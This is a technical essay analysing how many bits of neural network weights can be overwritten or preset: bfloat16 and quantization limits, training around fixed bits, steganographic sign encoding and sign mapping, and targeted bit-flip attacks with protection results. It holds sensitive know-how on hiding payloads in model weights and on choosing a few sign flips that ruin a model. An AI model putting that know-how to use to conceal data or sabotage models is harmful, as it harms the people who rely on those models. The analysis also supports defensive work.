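Language models are usually distributed in bfloat16. If a network works without the 19 or 20 lowest bits of each float32 weight, converting it to bfloat16 removes 16 of those bits and leaves only 3 or 4. The expendable share of the file falls from about 60% to between 19 and 25%. In a model with 7 billion weights, 4 bits per weight is still 3.5 GB.

The overwriting experiments don't test this inference directly. None of their networks had more than 176 million weights, and Foundjem and colleagues list lower-precision formats as untested.

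Experiments with small changes confirm that bfloat16 does not keep the low-order bits of float32. *(A)iSpy* (2026) tests a hidden mark made by changing individual weights by about 0.000001. In Qwen2-1.5B, a language model in bfloat16, 38% of the mark's bits were wrong as soon as the model loaded in one test, and 50%, no better than chance, in another. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.0001 apart, so rounding usually erases a change of 0.000001.

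*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that small fine-tuning updates can be lost in the same way when developers convert the weights to bfloat16. But the number of lost changes is a poor guide to their effect, since a large share can be lost without altering the model's behavior.

### A check against quantized language models

Quantization provides an indirect check because its rounding errors can be converted into an equivalent number of overwritten bits. The table shows the effect of plain rounding to integers when 32 weights share one scale. The calculation uses the typical ratio of largest to root-mean-square value that Chen and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B.

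| Bits per weight after rounding | Typical error, relative to a root-mean-square weight | Float32 bits one could overwrite for the same error | Bfloat16 bits one could overwrite for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.6% | 17.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 2.3% | 19.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 10% | 21.6 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 24% | 22.8 | 6.8 |

Overwriting 3 or 4 bits of a bfloat16 weight should therefore do about as much damage as rounding it to 6 bits. Language models tolerate considerably more damage than that. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B on Wikipedia text after rounding by several methods, two of which are shown here.

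| Average bits per weight | Perplexity with HPTQ | Perplexity with GPTQ | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (bfloat16) | 11.0 | 11.0 | none |
| 4.125 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| 3.125 | 12.5 | 15.2 | 0.13 to 0.32 |
| 2.125 | 22.6 | 358 | 0.7 to 3.5 |

By this comparison, 3 or 4 is a cautious estimate of how many low-order bits can be overwritten in each bfloat16 weight, and a large model might tolerate 5. The 4-bit rounding that barely affected Qwen3-32B's benchmark accuracy was equivalent to overwriting 5 or 6 bits of bfloat16. The tests by Zhou and colleagues showed that smaller models tolerate less.

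The comparison also somewhat understates the harm from overwriting. GPTQ offsets the rounding errors it has already made by adjusting the weights it has not yet rounded, but someone who writes a fixed payload into every weight cannot compensate this way. An overwritten model would probably do worse than a carefully quantized one with the same average error.

At 2 bits per weight, the outcome depends heavily on the method and even on chance. *BitShare* (2026) repeated the quantization of Llama-3-8B five times with GPTQ and a clipping step, and the perplexities ranged from 20.9 to 35.6. Reordering the same sample texts, which affects only the rounding of sums during the procedure, moved the perplexity from 21.2 to 26.4. The paper's own two methods gave perplexities between 13.1 and 15.0.

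Models can work with even fewer bits per weight if they are trained with quantized weights, either from the start or in continued training. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models trained with 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 bits per weight. Relative to model size, the logarithm of perplexity followed a nearly straight line from 16 bits to 2, then departed from it suddenly at 1 bit.

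The numbers a language model computes as it runs, called activations, have less spare precision than its weights. In *Harmonia* (2026), groups of 32 activations shared one exponent, and accuracy dropped sharply when their mantissas had fewer than 8 bits. For the keys and values that a model stores while it reads a text, the sharp drop came below 5 bits. Sharing an exponent makes the smaller numbers in a group less precise, so these counts aren't directly comparable with the mantissa bits of a bfloat16 weight.

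A language model already stored in an integer format has little room for overwriting. Rounding to the nearest integer gives a typical error of 0.29 steps. Overwriting the lowest bit with random data adds an error of 0.71 steps, overwriting two bits adds 1.6, and overwriting three adds 3.2. Once the rounding error is included, overwriting k bits reduces precision by roughly k + ½ bits. An 8-bit model with two overwritten bits would be about as accurate as a 5.5-bit model, which is probably acceptable. A 4-bit model with one overwritten bit would have only about 2.6 bits of precision, a range where the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B rises steeply.

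## Training a network around bits that are fixed in advance

The overwriting experiments changed the weights of a trained network without training it further. A network can usually hold more arbitrary bits if they are set before training ends, because training then adjusts the remaining bits to suit them.

In *MATIC*, Kim, Howe and colleagues (2017) measured the error of a small digit classifier on one chip, with and without training it around faulty memory bits. Lowering a chip's supply voltage saves energy, but some memory cells then return the same bit whatever was stored there. At 0.50 volts, these faults raised the classifier's error from 9.4% to 70.7%. They then mapped the faulty cells and trained the network with those bits held at their faulty values, which brought the error down to 13.0%.

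### How training compensates

Training can compensate for a fixed bit by changing the other bits of the same weight. Suppose a weight should have the 8-bit value 39, which is 32 + 4 + 2 + 1, and the bit worth 8 is stuck at 1. If the other bits stay the same, the weight becomes 47. Switching off the 4, the 2 and the 1 gives 40, so the error falls from 8 to 1. If the top bit, worth −128, is stuck at 1, the nearest possible value is −1, which leaves an error of 40 that other weights have to make up for.

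When a payload fixes a weight's lowest bits, adjusting the higher bits of the same weight helps little. Choosing them to bring the weight as close as possible to its trained value only lowers the typical error to that of plain rounding, a gain of half a bit per weight. Any larger gain has to come from changing other weights, which can take the network to a different solution.

### Counting free dimensions

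Suppose a network has n weights and one output, and must fit d training examples exactly. Each example gives one equation that the weights must satisfy. In the two-weight model y = abx, the equation ab = 1 reduces the possible settings from a plane to a curve. Each further equation normally removes another dimension. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that for networks with smooth nonlinear functions, any settings that fit perfectly normally form a surface with n − d dimensions. With several outputs, the number of equations is d times the number of outputs.

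Fixing a weight adds one more equation and so removes another dimension. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. Fitting 50,000 images with ten outputs each takes 500,000 equations, so by this count more than 95% of the weights could be fixed without ruling out a perfect fit.

The count doesn't guarantee that a perfect fit exists. For example, if ab must equal 1, fixing a at 10 leaves the solution b = 0.1, but fixing a at 0 leaves no solution. Cooper proved that weights that fit perfectly exist for certain networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. In *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), Cooper expects them to exist in much narrower networks too.

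The count is too strict for a classifier, because a correct label only requires the right output to be the largest. The digit network on the chip had about 3,500 weights, far fewer than its training images, but training around the faults still removed most of the damage.

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, measured how many free dimensions training needs in practice. They let small image classifiers move only along a limited number of random directions from their starting weights. With too few directions, training almost never reached a given accuracy, and just above a sharp threshold it almost always did. The threshold was a small fraction of the number of weights, which ranged from about 20,000 to 270,000. They explain it with the formula

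threshold ≈ D − w²

where D is the number of weights and w² measures how large the set of good enough settings looks from the starting point. Demanding a lower loss shrinks that set and raises the threshold. Starting from a partly trained network lowers it. A network that has to meet a demanding standard therefore has fewer dimensions to spare.

Fixing low-order bits restricts a network less than fixing whole weights does. The weight can still move, but only in larger steps.

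### Three trained bits and 29 fixed ones

Cristian Ivan tested this restriction in *Bit-wise Training of Neural Network Weights* by training the bits of each weight separately. A weight with k bits has the value

(−1)^s × 2^α × (a_0 + 2a_1 + 4a_2 + … + 2^(k−2) a_(k−2))

where s is the sign bit, the a's are the magnitude bits, and α is a constant for each layer. This is an integer format with a shared scale, so there is no exponent to protect.

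Gradient descent makes small changes, but a bit can only be 0 or 1. Ivan gave each bit an adjustable number x, with the bit set to 1 when x is above zero and to 0 otherwise. This step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its slope is zero and gradient descent can't use it to tell which way to move x. When computing slopes, the method instead treats the step as a straight line with slope 1. Repeated small updates can then push x across zero and flip the bit. To keep a bit fixed, Ivan left its x at its starting value.

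The main test used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 32-bit weights and more than 17 trained bits, the network reached about 88% accuracy, slightly less than a normally trained copy. Accuracy rose as Ivan trained fewer bits, and matched the normal copy's when only the sign and the top two magnitude bits were trainable. Training the sign alone lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points.

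Ivan filled the other 29 bits with random noise, passages from *Hamlet*, or the weights of 29 other ResNets that used one bit per weight. None of these changed the accuracy significantly over ten runs of each. The fixed bits make up 91% of the weights' storage, or about 40 MB in a network of this size.

The figure of 29 depends on storing the weights in 32 bits. If the largest possible magnitude is 1, the top two magnitude bits are worth 1/2 and 1/4, and the 29 fixed bits together add an offset between 0 and 1/4. A weight with an offset of 0.1 can be ±0.1, ±0.35, ±0.6 or ±0.85. The network is therefore a 3-bit network in which training chooses each weight from its own set of eight values. Storing the weights in 64 bits would presumably allow 61 fixed bits without making the network any more tolerant.

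Ivan suggests that the fixed bits improve accuracy by acting as a regulariser, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. The method may also just be bad at training many bits at once, since normal training adjusts every bit and does equally well.

Ivan also changed the bits of two normally trained networks, a small digit classifier called LeNet and a six-layer convolutional network. He divided each layer's weights by the smallest nonzero one, rounded them to integers, and replaced the low-order bits with zeros, ones or random values. The lowest six bits could take any value without significantly affecting accuracy. The sign bit mattered most, followed by the top two magnitude bits. These are the same three bits that were enough in the training experiment. The count of six is a poor guide to other networks, because one unusually small weight makes the integer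 steps finer and so adds unimportant bits to the whole layer.

### Replacing and freezing whole weights

In *StegoNet*, Liu and colleagues tested redundancy more harshly with a method they call resilience training. They chose weights at random, replaced all the bits of each with part of a payload, and retrained the network with those weights frozen. LSB substitution preserves a weight's sign and rough size, but this method overwrites both. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after retraining.

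| Network and file size | No payload | 0.36 MB | 0.59 MB | 0.77 MB | 1.70 MB | 3.35 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, 4.2 MB | 70.9% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 54.4% | 32.5% | 0.7% |
| SqueezeNet, 4.6 MB | 57.5% | 56.8% | 53.2% | 48.3% | 35.4% | 4.1% |
| Compressed AlexNet, 6.6 MB | 57.0% | 55.4% | 57.2% | 54.1% | 38.2% | 3.9% |
| Compressed VGG-16, 10.8 MB | 70.5% | 68.3% | 71.2% | 69.1% | 68.4% | 22.6% |
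| GoogLeNet, 27 MB | 69.8% | 70.3% | 69.6% | 71.0% | 70.5% | 70.2% |

Liu and colleagues say a payload can take up about 15% of a model's size without reducing accuracy. That limit is too high for the two smallest networks, MobileNet and SqueezeNet, which each lost more than 4 points of accuracy with a payload of 0.59 MB (14% and 13% of their respective sizes). The largest payload tested on MobileNet, at 80% of the network's size, reduced its accuracy to 0.7%, close to random guessing.

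The limit doesn't hold for the larger, uncompressed networks. GoogLeNet kept 68.2% accuracy with a 12.75 MB payload, almost half the network's size. But if that payload had replaced whole float32 weights with random-looking bits, about 12,000 of the replaced weights, or one in 256, would have become infinite or not a number. A single such weight can ruin every output. The payload must have been stored in some other way, so GoogLeNet's result isn't a reliable test of replacing whole weights.

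### Why the two limits differ

The 91% and 15% limits count different kinds of bits. Ivan left the three most important bits of every weight free, but resilience training fixes both important and unimportant bits in some weights. The frozen values can also be unusually large. Liu and colleagues note that trained weights usually lie between −1 and 1, while a random value in, for example, an 8-bit format that runs from −2 to 2 has a typical size of about 1.2.

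Frozen weights of ordinary size seem to do less harm. Rosenfeld and Tsotsos (2018), in *Intriguing Properties of Randomly Weighted Networks*, fixed most of the weights in convolutional networks at random values and trained the rest. These networks often performed as well as fully trained ones. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Deep Network Steganography*, kept all the weights of a trained network unchanged, inserted filters (small groups of weights) between them, and trained those filters so that the enlarged network could do a different task.

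The difficulty of the task also matters, because a network can look more tolerant on a small image task than it would on one that uses more of its capacity. Ivan's network had 33 million trainable bits, three in each of 11 million weights. MobileNet has 4.2 million 8-bit weights, or almost the same number of bits before any are frozen. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, while ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. Ivan's network therefore had about 660 trainable bits per CIFAR-10 image, and MobileNet, with 15% of its weights frozen, had about 22 per ImageNet image. An ImageNet label alone carries about 10 bits of information, because it has 1,000 possible values.

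Even when retraining fails to restore a network's accuracy, the bits that can still change may have a setting that works. Hanif and Shafique (2023), in *FAQ*, simulated stuck memory bits in a ResNet-18 that classified photographs into 100 classes. At a fault rate of 10%, ordinary retraining recovered only 4.36 points of accuracy on average, but retraining with rounding that accounted for the faults recovered 66.97. The network therefore had a good setting that ordinary retraining didn't find. *STAR* (2026) reports a similar gap for hardware with stuck weights. At the higher fault rates, between 9 and 13%, a small CIFAR-10 network collapsed or stayed badly degraded under ordinary retraining, but it recovered when an additional repair signal guided the updates.

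### Language models

A language model's training data can far exceed what its weights could store. If we counted equations as Cooper does, a model as heavily trained as Llama-3-8B would have no free dimensions, though such a model doesn't need to predict every token perfectly.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training small language models on random strings until they could memorise no more. The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per weight in bfloat16 and 3.83 in float32. The 16 extra bits of float32 added only about 0.3 bits of capacity per weight, even though training could use all of them and storing more would have lowered the loss. This agrees with Ivan's result for low-order bits. But it suggests that freezing whole weights at arbitrary values would reduce a full model's capacity, because each frozen weight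 could no longer store its 3 or 4 bits.

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) show that how much freezing weights hurts performance depends on the task. They left the query and key weights of transformers at their random starting values and trained everything else. This did no harm in addition, bracket matching or judging the sentiment of reviews. The loss rose from 2.78 to 3.07 nats on Wikipedia text, and from 3.05 to 3.16 on educational web pages. Accuracy at memorising random pairs fell from 100% to 69%, although the frozen weights were only 8% of the total. The lost storage alone would not explain so large a drop, so the query and key weights probably also help the rest of the network store the pairs.

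A network can also tolerate frozen weights because training would have made little good use of them. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (2026), freezing all the attention weights at random values made little difference on most of the small tasks tested and improved accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper concludes that training on labels alone made limited effective use of attention in those settings. Freezing the feed-forward layers as well usually lowered performance.

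A trained language model can learn new facts with many of its weights frozen. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, taught 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B. With all attention weights and a random 35% of the feed-forward weights frozen, the model recalled 99% of the facts, as many as with every weight free. But the frozen weights kept their useful values from earlier training, so the result doesn't show that they could have held arbitrary data.

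The closest large tests of Ivan's approach are language models trained with few bits per weight from the start. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) describes the effect of lower precision as a reduction in the effective number of weights. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar formula, in which each extra bit helps less than the last. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training even with 1-bit weights and activations, and the best trade-off between model size and loss at about 4 bits.

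*Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 268 training runs to examine whether heavier training increases this extra loss. With only the weights stored in 4 bits, the extra loss grew by 43% on average as the training data grew from 10 to 100 billion tokens, and fell by 51% as the models grew from 74 to 594 million weights. The paper's fitted formula predicts an extra loss of about 0.019 nats for the largest of these models after 100 billion tokens, with 32 weights sharing each scale. By the paper's estimate of how loss falls with model size, using a model with 11% fewer weights would raise the loss by the same amount.

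For a model with the size and training data of Llama-3-8B, the same formulas give an extra loss of 0.016 nats, equivalent to losing 20% of the weights. This is a large extrapolation, since the largest model used to check the formulas had 973 million weights and was trained on 200 billion tokens. If it holds, missing bits raise the loss more after heavy training, but most of the bits in a 16-bit weight would still be spare. The weights in these runs simply had fewer bits, whereas Ivan's fixed bits gave every weight a different offset, which could raise a language model's loss more.

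## What sign bits can and cannot absorb

In Ivan's experiments, changing the sign bits of a trained network did more damage than changing any other bits. Flipping just two signs after training can reduce a network's accuracy to chance. Yet the signs of trained networks look random. Sakai and Ichikawa (2026) found in *Sign Lock-In* that general-purpose compression programs shrink them by less than 5%, and that most weights keep the sign they were randomly assigned before training.

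The two-weight model y = abx shows how a network can tolerate either starting sign for a weight but not a sign flip after training. Suppose the correct function is y = x, and b starts near zero. Training gives b the same sign as a, so the model learns the function equally well whether a starts at 1 or −1. Flipping the sign of a alone after training gives y = −x, which is wrong for every input except zero.

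### How often signs change during training

Sakai and Ichikawa counted a sign flip only when a weight moved clearly across zero, which in their main experiments meant from beyond 0.001 on one side to beyond 0.001 on the other. The table shows the result for 200,000 weights sampled from Pythia-1B, which was trained on 300 billion tokens.

| Number of flips during training | Share of weights |
|---|---|
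| 0 | 84.0% |
| 1 | 12.7% |
| 2 | 2.6% |
| 3 or more | 0.7% |

A weight that flips twice returns to its original sign, so only about 13% of the weights ended with a different sign. If training set signs independently of their initial values, about half would differ. In a convolutional network, about 91% of the weights never flipped.

Sakai and Ichikawa explain the rarity of repeated flips with a theorem. Each training step moves a weight only a short distance, so a weight can't change sign without passing through a narrow band around zero. Let p be the probability that a weight outside the band ever enters it, and let r be an upper limit on the probability that a weight returns after leaving. Every flip needs its own visit to the band, so

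probability of at least k flips ≤ p × r^(k − 1)

plus a small term for unusually large steps. Fitting a formula of this shape to the Pythia-1B counts gives p = 0.16 and r = 0.21, and the fit is close: it predicts that 0.54% of weights flip three times, and 0.56% did. The fit is rougher for the convolutional network, where it predicts 961 weights with two flips and the actual number was 703.

The theorem doesn't explain why most weights never flip, because that depends on p. The paper also gives a bound on p, but it allows for a weight that moves toward zero by the largest possible step every time. The largest steps measured in the paper were about 0.00023, and the typical starting size was 0.02, so 200 such steps could bring almost any starting weight to zero. The bound is therefore not useful for a run of thousands of steps, and the low value of p has been observed but not fully explained.

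Flips were rarer with lower learning rates, larger batches of training data and wider networks. They were also rarer in larger models, in a comparison of twelve language models with 31 million to 12.9 billion weights. But each of those models trained for only 1,000 steps on 64-character pieces of Shakespeare, so Pythia-1B is better evidence about full training.

Signs can change more often if training forces them to. When Sakai and Ichikawa added a very strong penalty that pulled weights toward zero, signs kept flipping throughout training, and the language model's perplexity rose only moderately. Ordinary training seems to keep the starting signs because it puts little pressure on them to change, not because the network depends on those particular signs.

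### Choosing signs before training

If training mostly keeps the starting signs, an engineer can choose them in advance. Sakai and Ichikawa did this to save storage. For each weight matrix, they multiplied two narrow random matrices and used the signs of the product as the starting signs. Anyone with the random seed can regenerate this pattern, so the signs need almost no space. To help preserve the pattern, they redrew starting weights that were too close to zero and, early in training, penalised weights that drifted back toward zero.

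The table shows the best perplexity that some of their language models reached on new text.

| Weights | Ordinary training | Preset signs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 million | 5.22 | 5.61 | +0.39 |
| 1.9 million | 4.55 | 4.69 | +0.14 |
| 4.8 million | 4.67 | 4.64 | −0.03 |
| 99.5 million | 4.87 | 4.78 | −0.09 |
| 512 million | 4.93 | 4.94 | +0.01 |

The preset signs hurt only the two smallest models. The larger ones had far more capacity than their training data could use, so restricting their signs was unlikely to hurt them. With ordinary training, the model with 99.5 million weights had a worse best result than the one with 1.9 million, and by the end of training it had overfitted so badly that its perplexity was 18.09.

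ImageNet is a harder test. After compression to 4 bits per weight, a ResNet with preset signs had the correct class among its top five guesses for 81.3% of images, against 83.8% for an ordinary ResNet. This gap suggests that preset signs can reduce accuracy, although some of it could come from differences in how the two networks were compressed.

The patterns also didn't survive perfectly. In a small language model, the strongest measures reduced sign changes of any size to about one weight in 1,000 per step, and raised perplexity by about one point. Over 12,000 steps, that still averages about 12 changes per weight. Most of them probably came from a minority of weights that hovered around zero.

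A payload could also supply the starting signs. Encrypted data look random, and so do ordinary starting signs, so a network that starts with a payload in its signs should train as well as any other. If its signs then changed as often as those of Pythia-1B, about 13% of the payload's bits would be wrong at the end. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits from which a reader can repair errors. If a share q of the bits is wrong, the most that such a code can deliver per weight is

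1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

bits, assuming that the errors are independent and the reader can't tell which weights are less reliable. For q = 0.13, this is about 0.44 bits per weight, without any change to the training method. This is an estimate from the flip counts, not a measured capacity.

### Sign encoding

Sign encoding, a method from Song and colleagues, pushes the signs toward a message while the network trains. A positive weight stands for 1 and a negative weight for 0. If s_i is the sign that the message requires for weight w_i, written as +1 or −1, the method adds this penalty to the loss:

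(λ / n) × Σ max(0, −w_i s_i)

Here n is the number of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Only weights with the wrong sign add to the sum, and each adds its absolute value. The penalty therefore pushes them all toward zero with the same force, λ/n. This force is small, about 0.0001 for a network with 460,000 weights and λ = 50.

Some signs stay wrong because correcting them would raise the task loss by more than it would lower the penalty. Suppose training on the task alone would give a weight the value w*, which has the wrong sign, and the loss has curvature h for this weight. The penalty moves the weight toward zero by λ/(nh). If w* is farther from zero than that, the weight keeps the wrong sign. If w* is closer, the weight settles at about zero and small fluctuations decide its final sign, because the penalty disappears once the weight crosses zero. Signs are therefore easiest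 to set where the curvature is low, as it is for many weights in a network with surplus units.

Song and colleagues encoded greyscale training images, with eight signs for each pixel. They expected errors, so they avoided compressed data, where a single wrong bit can ruin a whole file. The network for CIFAR-10 could hold 56 images. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points and the average error in the recovered pixels, whose values run from 0 to 255.

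| Task | Accuracy, λ = 10 | Pixel error, λ = 10 | Accuracy, λ = 50 | Pixel error, λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.07 | 36.0 | −0.58 | 3.5 |
| Faces, 530 people | −0.09 | 39.9 | −2.63 | 7.5 |
| Faces, gender | −0.13 | 2.5 | +0.01 | 0.15 |
| Faces, gender (other photographs) | +0.17 | 37.3 | −0.20 | 5.2 |

The pixel errors give a rough estimate of how many signs were wrong. If each sign is wrong with probability q, independently of the others, the average pixel error is about 256q / (1 + q). Completely random signs would give an error of 85. For CIFAR-10, an estimated 16% of the signs were wrong at the lower penalty and 1.4% at the higher one. An ideal error-correcting code could then store about 0.36 and 0.89 bits per weight, respectively. For face recognition, the estimated share of wrong signs fell from about 18% to 3%.

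The lower penalty hardly affected accuracy, but it left many signs wrong in three of the four tasks. The higher penalty set nearly all the signs correctly, but it clearly reduced accuracy in the two tasks with more than two classes. The networks for those two tasks had lost only 0.14 and 0.13 points when the lowest 18 bits of each weight were overwritten. Setting one sign bit per weight therefore reduced their accuracy more than overwriting 18 low-order bits, even though training could adapt to the signs but not to the overwriting.

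Linear models have no hidden units to compensate for a wrong sign. With weaker penalties, the models that classified film reviews lost 0.8 to 1.2 points. The models that sorted newsgroup posts lost at most 0.3 points, perhaps because they had almost nine times as many weights.

### Sign mapping

In *StegoNet*, Liu and colleagues propose a method called sign mapping that seems to avoid this problem. It goes through a trained network's weights and matches each bit of a payload to a weight that already has the right sign, positive for 0 and negative for 1. They give its capacity as one bit per weight, or 16.45 MB for VGG-16. With a 12.75 MB payload, VGG-16's accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 70.5% before.

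If the method changes no signs, the network keeps its original weights and its accuracy can't change, so this result is not evidence of tolerance. The payload must then be in the record of which weights to read.

A network with only two weights, the first positive (sign bit 0) and the second negative (sign bit 1), can spell out any message. To send 0110, the sender tells the reader to look at weights 1, 2, 2 and 1. But that list is just the message written in different symbols.

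The same is true of any network and any way of writing the record. The reader has the weights and the record. The weights are the same for every message, so different messages need different records. There are 2^m possible messages of m bits, so there must be at least 2^m possible records, and telling them apart takes at least m bits, which is the length of the message.

One kind of record reaches this minimum. Count a + sign as 0 and a − sign as 1. For each of the first m weights, the sender writes 0 if the sign matches the message bit and 1 if it doesn't. If the signs are +, −, +, + (0100) and the message is 1101, the record is 1001. The reader flips the bits of 0100 wherever the record has a 1, which gives 1101. The reader needs the signs to decode the record, but they don't store any of the message.

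Reading the weights in order and skipping every one with the wrong sign is less efficient. A random payload would use two weights per bit on average, so VGG-16 would run out of weights after about 8.2 MB. The 12.75 MB payload could fit only if its bits were matched to weights in some other order. But identifying one weight among 138 million takes 27 bits, so a plain list of positions would take up about 344 MB, two thirds of the size of the network.

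The paper also reports a 1.70 MB payload in ResNet-18, whose signs total only 1.39 MB. Unless this is a mistake, some signs must have been used more than once, as in the two-weight example.

Liu and colleagues don't say that sign mapping alters signs that fail to match, or explain how they store the record of chosen weights. They do say that value mapping, a related method, replaces bits. In resilience training, a short random seed is enough to find the chosen weights again, but a seed can't replace the record in sign mapping because the choice of weights depends on the payload.

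The reported accuracies make it unlikely that the mismatched signs were altered, which would have made the record unnecessary. A random payload of 12.75 MB would require about 53 million sign flips in VGG-16, or 39% of its weights. MobileNet's accuracy did fall from 70.9% to 68.3% with a 0.36 MB payload, more than the 1% random variation the paper allows for. If its weights were unchanged, the difference must come from the testing.

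In one experiment, they mapped a payload of about 3.4 million bits to the signs of AlexNet's weights and then trained all of its layers further. They reported that 0.0% of the mapped signs flipped, while about half of the payload bits written by LSB substitution changed. This experiment does support the finding that signs persist, although fine-tuning usually changes weights much less than training from scratch does.

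### Flipping signs after training

Flipping the sign of a weight w changes it by −2w. If the loss has curvature h for that weight, it rises by about

½ h (2w)² = 2hw²

which is four times the predicted damage from deleting the weight. Overwriting the lowest 20 bits of a float32 weight does only about 0.1% as much damage as deleting it. One sign flip should therefore do as much harm as overwriting 20 bits in each of about 4,000 similar weights.

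Even so, a network can tolerate many random sign flips. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, tested 48 ImageNet classifiers and found that up to 100,000 random flips didn't consistently reduce the accuracy of many of them. In ResNet-50, 100,000 flips would affect one weight in 256. By the formula above, this should do nearly as much damage as overwriting 22 bits of every weight, but ResNet-50 tolerated only 19 in Mei and Stamp's tests. Either the formula overstates the damage from random flips or the most tolerant classifiers were larger than ResNet-50.

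Sign flips do far more damage when someone chooses which weights to flip. Two flips reduced the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 by 99.8% of its original value, leaving it close to random guessing. After ten flips, 43 of the 48 classifiers lost more than 60% of their accuracy. Larger networks were not clearly more resistant, so surplus weights offer little protection against well-chosen flips.

Large weights matter most because the predicted damage grows with the square of the weight. At the same curvature, the predicted damage from flipping a weight's sign is a hundred times as great if the weight is ten times as large. The formula is only a rough guide for such large changes, but it explains why a weight's size helps to predict the damage from a flip.

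A weight's position also matters. The first layers of an image classifier contain small filters that detect simple features such as edges. The network applies the same filter all over the image, so one wrong weight distorts that feature everywhere, and every later layer depends on the result. In ShuffleNetV2, the largest weights are in the later layers, and flipping the sign of the largest one reduced accuracy by only 0.13%, while flipping the sign of the largest weight in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%.

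Galil and colleagues also tested language models on 50 mathematics problems. Two sign flips cut Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking's accuracy from 78% to 0%, and the model began repeating the same sentence. With 27 random flips in its first five blocks instead, it still solved 70% of the problems. The model routes each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The two damaging flips were in different experts, so many tokens would not have used either altered weight directly. Attention probably spread the damage by carrying corrupted numbers from one token to later ones.

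Early layers aren't the most sensitive part of every model. In Qwen3-4B, flipping the signs of the 30 largest weights in the first five blocks reduced accuracy by only 2.3%, or one problem, while flipping the signs of the 14 largest weights in the whole model reduced accuracy to zero.

Since so few weights are critical, protecting them could prevent much of the damage. Galil and colleagues ranked weights by how critical they seemed and protected the top ones. They then used the Bit-Flip Attack, an earlier method that uses data to search for harmful flips, to change up to ten bits. The table shows the average share of accuracy lost.

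| Network | No protection | 0.001% of weights protected | 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 89% | 59% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | 94% | 39% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82% | 41% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44% |

The paper concludes that protecting 1% of the weights nullifies the attack in every model tested, but MobileNet-V2 still lost almost half its accuracy. It is the smallest of the four networks, and protecting 0.001% of its weights means protecting only about 30.

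### Which signs remain free

Before training, almost any random-looking pattern of signs works, and even a regular pattern does little harm if the network is large for its task. During training, most signs can still be set, but this can reduce accuracy on harder tasks. After training, the other weights have adapted to the signs, so few signs can be changed without harm. Even the sign symmetry of tanh units allows only one sign choice per unit that leaves the network's output unchanged.

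Randomizing the signs of very small weights also does little damage. If the weights follow a bell curve, the smallest tenth account for only 0.05% of the sum of squared weights. Randomizing their signs would flip about half of them and, if curvature doesn't depend on weight size, do about as much damage as overwriting the lowest 20 bits of every float32 weight. Randomizing all the signs would produce a typical error of about 140% of the size of the weights, and no trained network could be expected to work after that.

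## The few bits that matter, and how spare bits can protect them

Random sign flips often do little harm, but two well-chosen ones can ruin a network. Other bits show the same gap between the average and the worst case. Suppose one bit in ten million is critical, so that flipping it alone ruins the network. A trial that flips 1,000 random bits then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a critical one. Tests with random errors can therefore easily miss such bits, and researchers have to search for them directly.

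### Single flips in float32 weights

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) flipped one bit at a time in 19 image classifiers. They called a weight vulnerable if flipping at least one of its bits made the network lose more than 10% of its accuracy. In eight small digit classifiers, they tried every bit of every weight. In the larger networks they tried only exponent bits, and for ImageNet only the top exponent bit in random samples of 20,000 weights. Their counts of vulnerable weights in the larger networks are therefore probably slightly too low.

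In 18 of the 19 networks, 40 to 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Every network had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit destroyed over 90% of the accuracy. Only flips from 0 to 1 did damage, and most of the damage came from the top exponent bit. For example, the weight 0.15625 has the exponent field 01111100. Flipping the top bit makes the weight enormous. The next five bits are already 1, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight, which is at worst like deleting it. Flipping either of the last two bits makes the weight two or four times as large.

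Only about half of the weights were vulnerable because ReLU blocks many of the errors. The inputs to a layer that follows a ReLU are never negative, so a huge negative weight makes the sum hugely negative, the unit outputs zero, and the network loses one unit. A huge positive weight instead produces a huge output that swamps everything else. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative sums through, 99% of the weights became vulnerable.

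Surplus weights gave no protection, since doubling the width of a digit classifier left the vulnerable share at 50%. Limiting the size of the numbers helped. Capping each unit's output at 6 reduced the share in one network from 47% to 3%, and quantizing the digit classifiers reduced it from 50% to 1 or 2%.

A single random flip is still unlikely to do serious damage. In VGG-16, 42% of the weights were vulnerable through one of their 32 bits, so a random flip has about a 1.3% chance of reducing the network's accuracy by more than 10% of its value. After 52 random flips, however, the chance that at least one was harmful reaches 50%. Since VGG-16 has 4.4 billion bits, 52 flips is an error rate of only about one in 85 million.

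Galil and colleagues found that flipping a single sign bit can severely damage a network. Hong and colleagues had earlier concluded that sign flips can't do this, but they didn't flip any sign bits in their ImageNet networks.

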